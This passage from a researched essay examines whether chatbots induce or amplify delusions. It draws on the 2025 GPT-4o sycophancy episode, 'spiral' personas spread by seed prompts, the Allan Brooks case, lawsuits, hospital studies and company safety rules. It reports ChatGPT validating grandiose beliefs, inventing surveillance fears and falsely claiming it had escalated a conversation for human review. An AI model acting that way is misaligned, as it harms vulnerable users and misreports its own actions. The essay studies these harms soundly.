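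This was close to a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control divide people or periods much as an experimenter would. If a chatbot's agreement amplifies delusions, ChatGPT users should have expressed more delusional beliefs after 25 April and fewer after the withdrawal, while users of rival chatbots should have shown no such change.

The companies' counts cannot test this prediction. OpenAI's estimates date from October and include no figure for April, and Anthropic's cover a different chatbot. Hospital records would be unlikely to help either, because the update lasted only a few days. Suppose 500 million people were using ChatGPT and two in ten thousand have a first psychotic episode each year. About 1,100 of them would have one in any four-day period without the update. If the update raised the risk by 10%, it would add about 110 cases, scattered across many countries,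 and doctors might not see them until weeks later.

The messages would be a better measure. OpenAI could count how many endorsed a delusion each day among people who were already regular users before the update. Outside researchers could make the same comparison on a small scale with the Stanford logs, eleven of which have dated messages spanning at least 346 days. But the people who contributed those logs volunteered because they had been harmed, and many may have been getting worse that spring even without the update.

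Even if a belief clearly grew stronger in late April, the cause would be hard to identify, because OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o on 27 March and let ChatGPT draw on users' past conversations from 10 April. The withdrawal returned users to an earlier GPT-4o that was already quite agreeable, so a small fall afterwards would not show that agreement was harmless.

### The "spiral" personas

Public posts are another way to date the change in users' beliefs. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, described Reddit users who announced that they had "awakened" a chatbot persona with its own name and personality. They posted long statements on its behalf, often about AI consciousness and AI rights. Messages from different personas repeatedly mentioned spirals, recursion and a flame that stood for self-awareness, and many contained rows of alchemical symbols.

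Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a small number over the next few months, and a surge at the beginning of April. The vast majority had started with GPT-4o. The surge came too early for the 25 April update to have caused it, and Lopez thought the March update was a more likely cause.

Some users also posted material for others to copy. "Seeds" were short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" were longer files for recreating a particular persona in a new conversation or another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced the expected kind of persona, even in a newer version of ChatGPT.

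Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand and recorded 115 cases on Reddit. From these, Lopez guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Most cases did not involve psychosis, and some of the relationships seemed harmless, but Lopez thought most personas reinforced false beliefs.

This method can reveal a pattern but measures it poorly, because someone who searches for accounts about spirals and awakenings will find accounts that resemble one another. Lopez also noticed that many of the users had a history of heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness, or an interest in mysticism. But there was no comparison group, and forums about awakened machines would attract people interested in mysticism anyway. Chatbots had written most of the posts, so it is often unclear what the users themselves believed, and some may have been playing a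 game.

Readers objected most to the word "parasitic". Lopez used it because the personas seemed to harm users while leading them to produce more personas. One reader replied that Lopez was ignoring the users' own reasons, since someone who believed that a conscious being was trapped inside ChatGPT might post its messages out of misguided kindness. Lopez answered that good motives did not make the result less harmful, and that the chatbots had also given users an inflated sense of their own importance. Other readers suspected that many users had already felt that way. Users' old posts might settle this in some cases, but many of the accounts were new or had long been inactive.

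The reader's objection is persuasive, because people's beliefs can explain the copying even if a persona has no aims of its own. The later post *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. The comparison would be more useful if it predicted something that an explanation based on users' beliefs did not.

### Did the likeness come from the model or from copying?

GPT-4o may have been a common source of spiral personas, producing them by itself, or the personas may have spread from person to person as people used each other's prompts. Both probably happened, but the evidence suggests that most of the shared themes came from the models.

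Some users were upset to find that other people had posted "their" insights, and thought someone had stolen them. They probably wouldn't have reacted this way if they had knowingly copied the ideas. Similar themes appear in private conversations. All 19 people in the Stanford study discussed awakening, consciousness or other metaphysical subjects with a chatbot. Lopez also points to conversations between two copies of Claude, which can drift into talk of spiritual bliss with no user involved. One reader had been recording related themes, such as recursion and the void, in the output of older models since 2023.

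Copying clearly contributed too. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with someone else's seed prompt. Users also moved personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

A working seed might only trigger a persona that the model was already likely to produce. One reader compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold without passing on much information. To test how much a seed passes on, researchers could add an odd detail to it, such as an invented place name, and ask the resulting persona to write a new seed for the next conversation. If the detail survived ten rounds, that would show that copying can preserve specific content. If it disappeared while the spirals remained, the spirals probably came from the model.

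Someone can also copy a prompt without adopting the belief behind it. If Paul, the imaginary stranger who read Ruth's posts, pasted her seed into his own chatbot, he must already have been curious about what would happen. It would count as transmission only if he then came to share her belief. Reddit posts seldom show what a person believed beforehand, so they are much better evidence for the spread of prompts than for the spread of beliefs.

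Lopez noticed the activity decline in August 2025, after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. A common source would produce this pattern. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days after users protested, and Lopez was giving an impression rather than a count. People may also have lost interest or, as Lopez reports, stopped believing after the chatbot made a claim that was too obviously false.

Public posts could make later models more likely to produce the same themes without a seed. Many of the personas' manifestos were explicitly meant for the training data of future chatbots, and Lopez advised developers to filter them out. Posts from April 2025 cannot explain the surge that month, because GPT-4o's training data ended earlier.

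### News coverage

News stories could also spread these beliefs. Readers of an article about a man who thought his chatbot was divine learn that this can happen, and may also learn what he typed. If Lopez's dates are right, national coverage did not start the surge. *The New York Times* published a long article about users with chatbot-related delusions on 13 June 2025, more than two months after the surge began. Coverage could still have influenced what later users expected from a chatbot, or encouraged some of them to try for an awakening.

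It could also lead to more reports without more cases. The Stanford team found some participants through the press and argued that giving people words for this kind of harm would help more of them come forward.

Much of the public discussion consists of warnings. For *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) searched a large Reddit forum for posts with words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments between July and December 2025, and estimated that 2.56% of the discussion was about delusions. Because they selected posts this way, the figure doesn't measure how common delusions are among users. In one post, a user described a friend with existing mental health problems who became psychotic after months with ChatGPT and declared that a mutual friend was a prophet. The post presents this belief as a sign of illness, which may make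 it less attractive to readers.

To find out whether coverage spreads delusions, researchers could count new claims of awakened chatbots before and after major stories, as they do with suicides after a celebrity's death. They could also check whether people began repeating a peculiar phrase from an article only after it appeared. That would be evidence of influence, as it was when the German patients shouted about flying sharks.

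WHO's guidelines already give journalists good advice on reporting suicides, including those that a family blames on a chatbot. A headline saying that a chatbot killed someone gives a single cause for the death and may present an allegation as fact. The rule against reporting the details of a suicide note also matters, because a person's last conversation with a chatbot can resemble a note, and lawsuits may make it public. A journalist can report that the chatbot failed to direct someone to help without printing the exchange.

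Similar restraint makes sense for stories about delusions. An article can explain how a chatbot encouraged someone's belief without reprinting a prompt that readers could paste into their own chatbot. To avoid reinforcing the material, the reader who had recorded themes in older models kept much of it in images that search engines could not read. Journalists could also report how people recovered, including what first made them doubt the chatbot. Stories of coping seem to help some people with suicidal thoughts, but the trials did not test whether such stories help people question a delusion.

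## Case reports, hospital records and surveys

Public posts rarely show what someone believed before they used a chatbot. Doctors and reporters who know the person can ask, and can sometimes read the whole conversation. Their accounts are the best evidence about individual histories. Hospital records and surveys give some idea of how common such histories are.

### Allan Brooks

On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi because his son had shown him a video about it. Within three weeks he believed he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. The fullest account is a *New York Times* article, reprinted as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. The reporters had his entire conversation, in which Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT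 more than a million.

Brooks had no history of mental illness. He had been through a bitter divorce, had closed his business because of it, and regularly used cannabis. He had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and advice about the divorce, and had come to trust it.

The belief began with Brooks's casual remark that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". By midnight he was asking whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". Over the following days it gave his ideas a name, reported that its simulations had cracked standard encryption, and told him to warn the authorities. When almost nobody answered his messages, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him. He spent about 300 hours in the conversation, skipped meals,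 slept little and used more cannabis. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance of it being real at close to zero. Gemini probably responded differently from ChatGPT because Brooks had given it the whole story in one message, without the ChatGPT conversation that had led up to it. When the reporters had Gemini and Claude models continue parts of that conversation, both confirmed his breakthroughs, as ChatGPT had.

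Brooks started with a vague idea about numbers and time, and ChatGPT added the claims about broken encryption, danger and surveillance. Nobody has reported any earlier sign of such beliefs, so his case is one of the better candidates for induction. The conversation began about a week after OpenAI started withdrawing its unusually sycophantic April update, so the problem was not confined to that version.

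Experts disagree about what happened to Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His own therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional, and Brooks points out that he had smoked for decades without such problems. If Vasan is right, the long nights may have been partly a symptom of mania that was already beginning. Brooks had something closer to an overvalued idea if the therapist is right, since he kept questioning it and gave it up when he got a credible answer.

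The belief also spread a little from person to person. Brooks sent screenshots to his best friend, Louis, who was drawn in along with other friends, although it is unclear how firmly they believed it.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the full transcript. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that when Brooks wanted to complain, ChatGPT told him it had sent the conversation for human review, which it had no ability to do. Adler also ran software that OpenAI had helped develop to detect this kind of behaviour. According to Futurism, it labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as unwavering agreement and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique. OpenAI told Fortune that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress (Nolan, 2025,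 *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

### A published psychiatric case

In a 2025 case report titled *"You're Not Crazy"*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never had psychosis or mania, but she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a prescription stimulant. She had also recently lost a lot of sleep. Stimulants and lack of sleep can each contribute to psychosis.

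Her doctors read the chat logs, so they did not have to rely on her memory of the conversation. The chatbot had encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication, but the psychosis returned three months later and she was readmitted.

Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a symptom check whether the symptom stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient takes it again. This patient's relapse resembles such a test, but she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant while still using chatbots intensively. The report therefore supports the idea that chatbots can amplify unusual beliefs in a vulnerable person, but it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of medication and lost sleep.

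### Adam Raine

Anyone who finds the following cases distressing can call or text 988 in the United States or call the Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK.

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also alleged OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. They brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took care.

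OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it.

These accounts could both be true. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still give harmful replies at other times, as the Stanford team found in its chat logs. If Adam's suicidal thoughts began years earlier, ChatGPT did not induce them, but it could have amplified them. Earlier risk also doesn't settle who is responsible, because people with such a history most need a safe reply. The court can read what ChatGPT wrote in the full conversation, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

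### The lawsuits in December 2026

In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine's and Brooks's cases among them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' motion, which discusses eight of the cases, including five wrongful-death claims about people aged 16 to 48. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

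Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints over two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. Their examples include the encouragement of delusions and failures to discourage suicide. Florida had already sued in June. Four of the five private suits will probably join the coordinated cases in San Francisco, and the fifth is about children's data.

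In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and died by suicide. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, while a separate state case concerns whether it contributed to her death. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) notes that Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, has settled claims against it. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that families did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

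The plaintiffs describe very different histories. A man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Lawyers for Joe Ceccanti's widow say that he was one of ChatGPT's earliest users and had no problems with it until GPT-4o arrived (Tech Justice Law, *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*). If this is accurate, his experience before and after GPT-4o can be compared, which most cases don't allow, though other things in his life may have changed at the same time.

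Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that two terms for a flourishing life appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The repetition could be a sign that ChatGPT was shaping Mathias's beliefs, but to judge that, a court would need to know who used the terms first and whether Mathias had been reading philosophy elsewhere.

A complaint presents one side's case, and families are more likely to sue if their relatives left chat logs that are damaging to OpenAI. The lawsuits could still produce valuable evidence, because courts can order OpenAI to hand over complete conversations and internal records that researchers have never seen.

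### Hospital records in Tennessee and Denmark

Doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and searched the hospital's records to count them. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes how they looked for words such as "ChatGPT" and kept patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes and classified the chatbot's part in each case as catalyst (it set off new symptoms), amplifier (it made existing symptoms worse), co-author, or object (the delusion was about the chatbot).

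*JAMA Psychiatry* published the results in October 2026, and Psychiatric News summarises them in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Of 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 had psychosis that the raters linked to chatbot use. The raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 of these cases (64%) and as the object of the delusion in six (21%). Only four patients fell into the other two categories, so the raters rarely saw the chatbot as a trigger.

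Another 28 patients had delusions about AI, although their notes contained no evidence that they had used it. AI seems to have entered these delusions through the culture at large, as radio and television did in earlier decades. A doctor who hears a patient talk about a conscious computer therefore shouldn't assume that the idea came from a chatbot.

Among the 28 patients whose psychosis the raters linked to chatbots, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use. A first episode is the first time someone becomes clearly psychotic, but milder symptoms often appear months earlier, so this result can be consistent with the finding that chatbots mostly amplified existing symptoms. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggested that people at this stage are vulnerable to what a chatbot tells them because they are confused by what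 is happening to them and "hungry for answers".

The high share of first episodes has other possible explanations. People in a first episode are usually young, and young people use chatbots more. Doctors also tend to take a fuller history from a new patient than from a long-standing one, so they may be more likely to record a new patient's use of ChatGPT.

The timing is also suggestive but not conclusive. Doctors saw 24 of the 28 patients after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. If cases had been spread evenly over the whole period, about 16 would have come after that date. The researchers link the difference to GPT-4o's sycophancy. However, ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, and doctors who read news stories about chatbots may have asked patients about them more often. These changes could produce the same rise without any change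 in the model.

The raters also worked from notes others had written for other purposes, and used categories that nobody had validated clinically. Someone may have written that a patient "became paranoid after talking to ChatGPT" when the patient had already been paranoid for weeks. A doctor who finds hints of earlier odd behavior in a patient's history may also write that the chatbot worsened an illness that it actually set off.

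In a larger search of this kind, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for signs of harm from chatbots. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that they mostly found worsened delusions, along with possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Some patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, such as understanding their symptoms or feeling less lonely.

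Mentions of harm in the records rose over time. Østergaard thought that part of the increase came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also thought that the records missed most cases, because his team could find only those that staff had described. Both claims are probably true. The Danish team acknowledged that the records do not prove a direct causal link, but Østergaard considered the evidence strong enough to advise caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

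Both hospital searches therefore suggest that amplification is more common than induction. They are less informative about people like Brooks, who never went into hospital and whose therapist did not think he was ill.

### Cases in the press

For much of 2025, press reports were the main source of cases. Nolan cites researchers who counted at least 17 people with delusions after long conversations with chatbots. In 2026 Hamilton Morrin and colleagues published a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* of cases reported in the media. They concluded that chatbots might validate or amplify delusions, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis, but that it was unclear whether chatbots could cause psychosis in people without that vulnerability.

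A review of this kind can describe patterns, but it depends on what journalists were able to learn and chose to print. For example, Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man in Florida, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT, and police later shot him dead. Nolan says he had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, while Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues say he had schizophrenia. His exact diagnosis matters less than that he was already seriously ill, but in other cases a missing detail could change the interpretation.

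Journalists also have reason to prefer surprising stories. A man with no psychiatric history who loses touch with reality is more newsworthy than a patient with schizophrenia who adds ChatGPT to an old delusion. The press may therefore make induction look more common than it is.

### Surveys of users and their friends

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. The questionnaire covered early symptoms of psychosis, such as feeling that ordinary events carry a special meaning, and how distressing respondents found them. Buck and Maheux compared AI users who scored above a cutoff with those who scored below it.

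| | Higher psychosis risk (241 users) | Lower risk (605 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Used chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Saw AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Saw AI as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Agreed that AI can reveal that they are special or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| Agreed that AI tells them how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |
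| Agreed that AI is an attempt by the powerful to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |

People at higher risk used AI more often and were more interested in emotional support. They were no more likely to have tried it, and their sessions were not significantly longer.

The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show whether frequent use leads to symptoms, symptoms lead to frequent use, or something else, such as loneliness, leads to both. Part of the association also arises because the questions about AI overlap with those about psychosis. Someone who believes that other people are plotting against him will tend to score highly on the psychosis questionnaire and to agree that AI gives him facts about the plot. Agreeing with a statement also doesn't mean that someone has a delusion. Plenty of people with no symptoms suspect powerful companies of wanting to control the world, and someone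 might agree that AI shows her she is special because it praised her essay.

The cutoff put more than a quarter of the sample in the higher-risk group, and most of these people will never develop psychosis. Still, the survey shows that many young people with early symptoms already discuss them with chatbots. If sycophantic replies do amplify delusions, many vulnerable people are exposed to that risk.

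In 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is by asking his readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it. He described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He did not reveal the subject beforehand, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part. The 4,156 replies described 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 close contacts, or 623,400 in total, which gives about one case per 8,000 people.

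The answer depends directly on that assumption. If readers knew only 50 people well enough to notice a delusion, the rate would be one in 2,700. To check the method, Alexander also asked readers how many of their contacts were identical twins or were called Michael. The resulting rates, 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, were close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. These checks support the assumed number of contacts, but it is much easier to know a friend's name than to know whether that friend has delusions.

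Alexander could classify 60 of the cases from readers' descriptions. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness. Another 19 had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. In 16, the person had no known risk factors and had picked up odd ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. The other six people had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic. From this he estimated that about one person in 100,000 develops such a psychosis each year.

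Even that lower estimate may overstate induction, because Alexander counted a person as having no risk factors if the reader didn't mention any, and a friend may not know about an earlier breakdown or a parent with schizophrenia. But the other groups could also include some cases of induction, since someone with a risk factor would not necessarily have become ill anyway.

### What each rate measures

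Vanderbilt's figure works out to one case per 7,700 patients. This is close to Alexander's one in 8,000 but doesn't confirm it, because the two studies measured different things.

| Rate | Among whom | What counts as a case | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7,700 | People receiving mental health care at Vanderbilt | Psychosis that raters linked to chatbot use | Over three years |
| 1 in 8,000 | Blog readers' estimated close contacts | Signs of AI psychosis that a reader noticed | About one year |
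| 1 in 1,400 | ChatGPT's weekly users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages, whatever the cause | One week |

Psychosis is far more common among psychiatric patients than among people's friends, so Vanderbilt's rate should have been much higher than Alexander's if both studies had used the same definition and found every case. The similar rates suggest that the hospital missed many cases, that Alexander's readers counted many people whom a doctor would not call psychotic, or both. Vanderbilt could count only patients whose chatbot use someone had recorded, and 16 of Alexander's 60 cases were not clearly psychotic.

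The third rate, OpenAI's 0.07%, includes people who have been ill for years. A 2018 review by Berta Moreno-Küstner and colleagues found that about 0.4% of adults have a psychotic disorder in a given year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resembled the general population, about 3.2 million would have a psychotic disorder. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 users a week is well below that, so it isn't evidence of an excess. There could still be one, because most people with psychosis don't show it in their messages every week.

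### How many cases coincidence would produce

Some chatbot users would become psychotic for the first time even if chatbots had no effect. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 216,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would develop a psychotic disorder each year.

Many of these people would also have been heavy users. If a tenth of them used ChatGPT several times a day, about the same share as among the lower-risk young people in the American survey, about 21,600 people a year would become psychotic for the first time during heavy use. This is far more than all the cases journalists and doctors have described. So a long list of reported cases is not, by itself, evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

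Suicide raises the same problem. WHO estimates that about 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no influence, and some of them would have discussed their feelings with it.

Coincidence could explain why Brooks became unwell while he was using ChatGPT, but not why the belief recorded in the logs included an attack on encryption that ChatGPT had invented. Such details are good evidence that the chatbot shaped the belief, but they don't show whether he would have developed a different grandiose belief that spring if he had never asked about pi.

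A large effect could also go unnoticed against this baseline. If Alexander's stricter estimate of one case per 100,000 were correct, and chatbots had caused every case, the incidence of psychosis would rise from 27 to 28 per 100,000. That would be about 8,000 more people a year among ChatGPT's users, but an increase of less than 4%.

### Studies that could find an excess

No published study appears to have tested whether first episodes of psychosis have risen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and, if so, whether chatbot use explains the rise. Denmark would be a good place to look, because its national registers record psychiatric diagnoses. With about six million people, it would probably have roughly 1,600 new cases a year, and chance typically moves that number by about 40. A 4% rise, or 64 cases, would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. But if one Dane in ten used chatbots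 heavily and heavy use doubled the risk, there would be about 160 more cases, which the registers should reveal.

Data from larger countries would be less affected by chance but just as affected by trends. In Ontario, Daniel Myran and colleagues (2025) found that the incidence of unspecified psychosis rose from about 30 per 100,000 in 2006–2015 to about 55 in 2018–2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. Cannabis, the pandemic and changes in diagnosis can all change the number of cases by much more than 4%. As with *13 Reasons Why*, the result would depend on how researchers estimated the expected number of cases.

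A better design would compare individuals. Marta Di Forti and colleagues (2019) compared 901 people in a first episode of psychosis with 1,237 others from the same areas. The odds of psychosis were about three times as high for daily cannabis users as for people who had never used it. Researchers could ask new patients and matched volunteers for permission to read their chat logs from the year before the patients became ill. Logs would be more reliable than memories, and they would let researchers check whether agreeable replies, rather than hours of use, were associated with illness.

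The main difficulty is that early symptoms may themselves lead people to chatbots, as Buck and Maheux's results suggest. Researchers would therefore need to measure symptoms first and follow people over time. Psychosis is too rare among ordinary users for this to be practical, but about a fifth of people whom specialists have identified as being at high risk develop it within two years. In a two-year study of 500 heavy users and 500 light users from this group, researchers would expect about 100 cases in each set of users if chatbots had no effect. If heavy use raised the risk by 40%, they would expect about 140 among the heavy users, and chance would seldom produce a difference that large.

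Heavy users might still differ in ways that nobody measured. To avoid this problem, researchers could randomly choose half of a group of people at high risk of psychosis and offer them either help with using chatbots less or a chatbot designed to be less agreeable. If fewer people in that half became psychotic than in the other half, chatbots had probably been contributing to the illness.

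## What companies and laws now ask of chatbots

Without waiting for such trials, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published rules on how their chatbots should treat people in distress, and California and New York have passed laws. OpenAI's rules mention delusions as well as suicide, while the two state laws mention only suicide and self-harm.

### How each company tells its model to disagree

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI extended the document's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. Under the revision, models should acknowledge what a user feels "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. Neither users nor developers who build apps on the model can switch this rule off.

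The Spec illustrates the rule with sample replies. In the first example, a user writes that newscasters on television can read his thoughts. The approved reply says that minds sometimes find meaningful patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters ever fail to mention what he is thinking. In the second, the user adds that this is stressing him and asks why the newscasters might be targeting him. The model should decline to give reasons, explain that stress can cause such experiences, and suggest a clinician or someone he trusts. OpenAI marks the reply from the first example as inadequate here because it ignores his distress. In the third, a user who hasn't slept for two nights wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow to "connect the final dots". In the approved reply, the model urges rest and does not search for flights.

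OpenAI has also approved a much blunter style. When it announced the changes, it published a sample reply to a frightened user who believed that planes were stealing his thoughts. The reply reads, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", and then offers breathing exercises. Flat contradiction often fails with delusions. The company's gentler example asks a question instead, but it begins by telling the user that he seems to have "noticed a strong link", which he could easily take as agreement.

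The Spec tells models to respond to indirect hints about suicide as well as explicit statements, to say that help exists, and to advise getting immediate help if the danger is imminent. They should "never change or quit the conversation". One reply it rejects does little more than tell the user to find a therapist.

Google's policy is close to the opposite. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, which compared companies' policies as of February 2026, Google lists self-harm under "dangerous activities". If its system flags a message as probably about suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. Because the conversation stops there, Gemini can't disagree with the user's reasons for despair. The review argues that ending a conversation this way may amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. It also points out that a phone number is not a safety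 plan, which a clinician and patient write together to list warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes the character the company wants Claude to have, without giving sample replies to deluded users. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and rules out white lies, flattery and attempts to make users dependent. It also says Claude should direct people to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever the business deploying it has asked for. The constitution treats Claude's consciousness as an open question but says Claude should not let users' expectations decide how it understands itself. That guidance is relevant to "awakened" personas, which tended to become whatever their users hoped for.

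The two approaches might produce much the same words in a single reply to Ruth, but they differ more when nothing looks like illness. OpenAI's rule depends on the model recognising a belief as ungrounded and potentially distressing, whereas a general duty of honesty applies to any false claim. But a general duty is harder to check, and it has not obviously worked better, since Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed far more delusions than GPT-5.4 in the replay tests.

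When Anthropic gave Claude a memory of past conversations in October 2025, it told Claude never to use memories that "discourage honest feedback", such as a user's preference for excessive praise. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a blog post on both companies' changes, welcomed this instruction but objected to another, which told Claude to prevent emotional attachment and listed "talking to you helps" as a warning sign. Many people might say that about a useful conversation, and a chatbot that became colder in response could hurt someone who had just confided in it.

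OpenAI reorganised its Spec again in October 2026, around five values that include minimising harm and supporting human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has a subsection called "consider context carefully" on how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

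One passage he quotes, which bears directly on overvalued ideas, says that a model can point out consequences a user has overlooked but risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. If the amateur physicist wanted help spending her savings on her theory of gravity, the model could warn her but should leave the decision to her. In the Iceland example, the model went further and withheld the flight search. A model therefore has to judge whether someone is making a bad choice or is too ill to choose, which psychiatrists find difficult even in person.

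### OpenAI's scores before and after the 2025 changes

OpenAI compared the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the one it released on 3 October. The table shows these results alongside the clinicians' comparison of the new model with the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Acceptable replies, August | Acceptable replies, October | Fall in failures | Clinicians' estimate of the fall since GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
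| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | about 90% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | about 60% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | about 95% | 42% |

Language models graded the replies in the August and October columns. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), they checked whether a reply contained anything the company's policy forbids. A score of 92% therefore means that most replies broke no rule, but it doesn't measure whether they helped the user.

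OpenAI warned that the failure rates do not represent ordinary use, because it had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This choice also makes the improvement look larger. Similarly, a pupil retested only on the questions she got wrong last month will probably score higher even if she has learned little.

*AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* suggests a different problem, that OpenAI may have trained the model too closely on the test. The table gives this some support. The two new tests, on psychosis and emotional reliance, showed the largest gains, but clinicians saw less improvement in those areas than in replies about suicide. The comparison is loose because the clinicians compared against an older model, but their ratings still suggest a real change, though one much smaller than 27% to 92%.

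The company also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations that it had selected as likely to go wrong. But GPT-5.4 later did worse on self-harm in DelusionEval's longer conversations, which shows that doing well on one set of conversations does not guarantee doing well on another.

### MentalHealthBench

In September 2026 OpenAI released a broader test that other developers can use. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) says that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build it, and argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and scored replies against broad criteria set in advance. People also ask chatbots about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support a friend, and a model could handle emergencies well but these questions badly.

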